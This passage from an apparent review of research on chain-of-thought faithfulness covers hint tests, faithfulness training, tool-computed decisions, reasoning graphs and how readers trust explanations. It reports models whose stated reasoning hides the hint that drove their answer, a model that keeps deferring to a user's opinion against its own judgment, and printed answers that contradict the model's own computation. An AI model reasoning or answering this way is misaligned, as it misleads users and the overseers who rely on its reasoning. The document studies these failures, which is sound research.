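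Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a version of the hint test. A model answered two-option questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint. They scored these predictions as

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model identifies as hint-driven. If it identifies none, its recall is zero, and so its G-mean is also zero.

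Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B four prompts. One asked it to use general principles, one asked for an exhaustive account of its reasoning, one defined faithfulness, and one described the test its reasoning would have to pass. Describing the test was effective, which suggests that the model can to some extent tell when a hint has decided its answer, but training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt. Instructions barely changed how gpt-oss-120b reasoned, so they varied its reasoning effort instead. More effort made little difference, and training scored 35 points higher than the best effort setting.

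None of these prompts required a particular field or template. A schema with a field for "anything in the prompt that influenced the answer" might do better than a general request.

### Training for faithfulness

When the models' reasoning left out the influence of a hint, Hase and Potts had them rewrite it to include that influence. They then trained the models towards the rewritten version and away from the original. On one set of logic questions, the second model's recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained models' own accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points.

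The training made the models more open about the influence of hints but did not make them less suggestible. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when a husband had said he would have it in the morning, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered "no". Afterwards, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and said it would normally answer "yes", but it still answered "no", saying it would adjust to the user's opinion.

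The improvement was also narrow. G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. When the researchers trained and tested models on ordinary variations of a question instead of hints, predictions improved by about two points. Training on one kind of test did not carry over to the other.

Somov and colleagues trained two models to follow edited structures using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edit and the other ignored it. The table shows each score before and after training.

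| Model and task | Accuracy | Consistent before edit | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, grading | 30% → 30% | 63% → 86% | 52% → 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, claims | 63% → 92% | 72% → 93% | 31% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, tables | 46% → 79% | 28% → 33% | 19% → 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 46% → 59% | 55% → 60% | 30% → 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grading | 17% → 34% | 35% → 31% | 27% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, claims | 72% → 71% | 51% → 50% | 26% → 29% |
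| Llama 3.1 8B, tables | 46% → 76% | 20% → 22% | 17% → 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 24% → 49% | 32% → 41% | 22% → 34% |

Strong faithfulness rose by more than ten points in only two of the eight cases, though the paper calls the improvement in faithfulness substantial. In one of those two, Llama on code, results varied widely between training runs. Accuracy and faithfulness also did not always improve together. In grading, Qwen followed edits much more often but was no more accurate. On claims, it became far more accurate and more consistent with its own checklists, but it was no better at following the researchers' edits to them.

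Training on reasoning tasks may also matter. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on film reviews, step necessity was 88% for o4-mini and 0.1% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and cite Grok-4's reasoning mode as a case where thinking without such training did not help. But xAI has not disclosed how it trained that mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it partly by its behaviour, so it isn't independent evidence for their explanation.

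### Computing the decision outside the model

A developer can also have a tool compute the final decision instead of the model. Somov and colleagues tested this in a further experiment, in which models filled in the structure and passed it to the tool. When the structure was edited, the model only had to pass on the edited version. Across eight models and four tasks, the gap fell below three points in most combinations of model and task. Small models were the main exceptions, because they often failed to write a correct tool call. Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 26 points in grading.

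The paper gives Qwen3-8B's original gap on claims as 63 points in one place and 41 in another, so the size of the reduction there is uncertain. The remaining gap is small either way, at most three points.

The paper concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness arose because models had difficulty applying the rule, although it attributes the failures on code to models bypassing the trace. The tool experiment alone can't separate these explanations. A model can copy a checklist into a tool call without adding up the items or accepting that they are true, so the gap would shrink under either explanation.

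Computing the decision with an external tool makes it follow from the structure, but the structure can still be wrong. With the tool, average accuracy rose from 28% to 29% in grading but fell from 59% to 50% on claims, from 49% to 28% on tables and from 40% to 30% on code. A model that computes the decision itself can still reach the right answer from a bad query or trace, which the tool makes impossible.

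### Decomposition and executable reasoning

Researchers have also tried to restructure the whole of the reasoning, for example by splitting a question into smaller ones. For the Paris train, a researcher could ask for the arrival time in London time in one request and the time difference in another. If the model answers each without seeing the rest, a hint in the original question has less opportunity to influence the steps.

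*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that, of the methods tested, splitting a question into smaller ones and answering them separately produced the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy. Decomposing the question within a single response came between that method and ordinary chain of thought on both measures. The results come from four tasks and one model, which is now several generations old.

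Another approach from 2023, by Lyu and colleagues, turns a word problem into a symbolic program and runs it. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, develop this idea by training models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations. For the Paris train, such a graph might look like this:

```json
[
  {"id": "departure",  "type": "const", "value": "14:30"},
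  {"id": "journey",    "type": "const", "value": "2:20"},
  {"id": "difference", "type": "const", "value": "1:00"},
  {"id": "london",     "type": "op", "op": "+", "inputs": ["departure", "journey"]},
  {"id": "paris",      "type": "op", "op": "+", "inputs": ["london", "difference"]}
]
```

Software runs the graph and gets 17:50, so the graph certainly produces the answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the graph follows from the question. If the model forgets the time difference, the software will return 16:50. If the model leaves out the time difference to match a hint that suggests 16:50, the graph will still run and show no sign of the hint. A graph could even contain nothing but the constant 17:50, which is why Senatorov and colleagues excluded graphs that ended in a constant from their arithmetic training data.

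Most errors arose before execution. On a modified version of GSM8K, wrong operations or formulas caused 72% to 87% of failures. Graph training with reinforcement learning gave the best average accuracy on four of five benchmarks, but on MATH it reached only 19%, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning.

Results on the modified GSM8K also show that a model can write a correct graph and then print an answer that doesn't follow from it. The researchers gave arithmetic symbols such as "+" new meanings, which they stated in the prompt, and had the model print its own answer after the graph. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct new result 44.3% of the time, but its printed answers were correct only 0.2% of the time. Of the printed answers, 42.0% matched the answers to the original problems, which the model had apparently memorized. A user who read the printed answer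 would probably assume that it came from the graph, though running the graph would have given the correct answer more often.

Senatorov and colleagues repeated the edit test from *Breaking the Chain* and found zero strong faithfulness on this benchmark for all four models. On MATH, strong faithfulness was 21.4% with training on example graphs alone and 40.2% with reinforcement learning. The reward included points for printing the answer that the graph implied, so the gain reflects training for agreement between graph and answer as well as the use of graphs.

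### How readers respond to orderly reasons

A structure that does not make reasoning more faithful may still make it more persuasive. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

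| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the model's reasoning increases acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct. The table does not support this for wrong answers, which readers accepted about equally often with the full reasoning and with none. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but that is only about four judgments, since each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. However, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance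 on incorrect answers as well as correct ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce that reliance, so a template that removes them might deprive readers of a useful warning.

Readers' opinions are also a poor guide to faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked readers whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The readers said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided reasons and 56.5% of the full reasoning. But only the full reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, the model that had produced the answers. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided reasons afterwards.

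Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw reasons for and against the answer, but whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, they would judge 66% of answers correctly with reasons on both sides and 71% with reasons for the answer only. Readers who saw both sides also rejected right answers more often, which matters more when most answers are right.

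In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants questioned a model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model was right on three questions out of four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, compared with 69%). Participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

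The arguments also worsened the participants' Brier score, from 0.329 to 0.376. The score measures the squared difference between stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing reasons against an answer only when a user's trust is high, which might limit the harm they do when the AI is right.

Readers noticed missing steps in an explanation less often than contradictions or invented details in a study by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Critical or Compliant?*. The study gave 800 people one explanation each of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with invented details, 39.4% of those that left out a critical step and 15.5% of the sound ones. Omissions barely lowered agreement with the verdict. This matters for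 faithfulness because a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint the model used is also incomplete, and its readers have no original version to compare it with.

Confident wording made readers less likely to notice errors but hardly changed how much they agreed with or trusted the model. Readers who agreed with a verdict tended to report fewer errors in the reasoning behind it.

The layout of a model's reasoning can make it easier to check. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested 125 participants on interactive displays that presented reasoning as steps, a program or a graph. Participants performed significantly better with these displays and preferred the graph.
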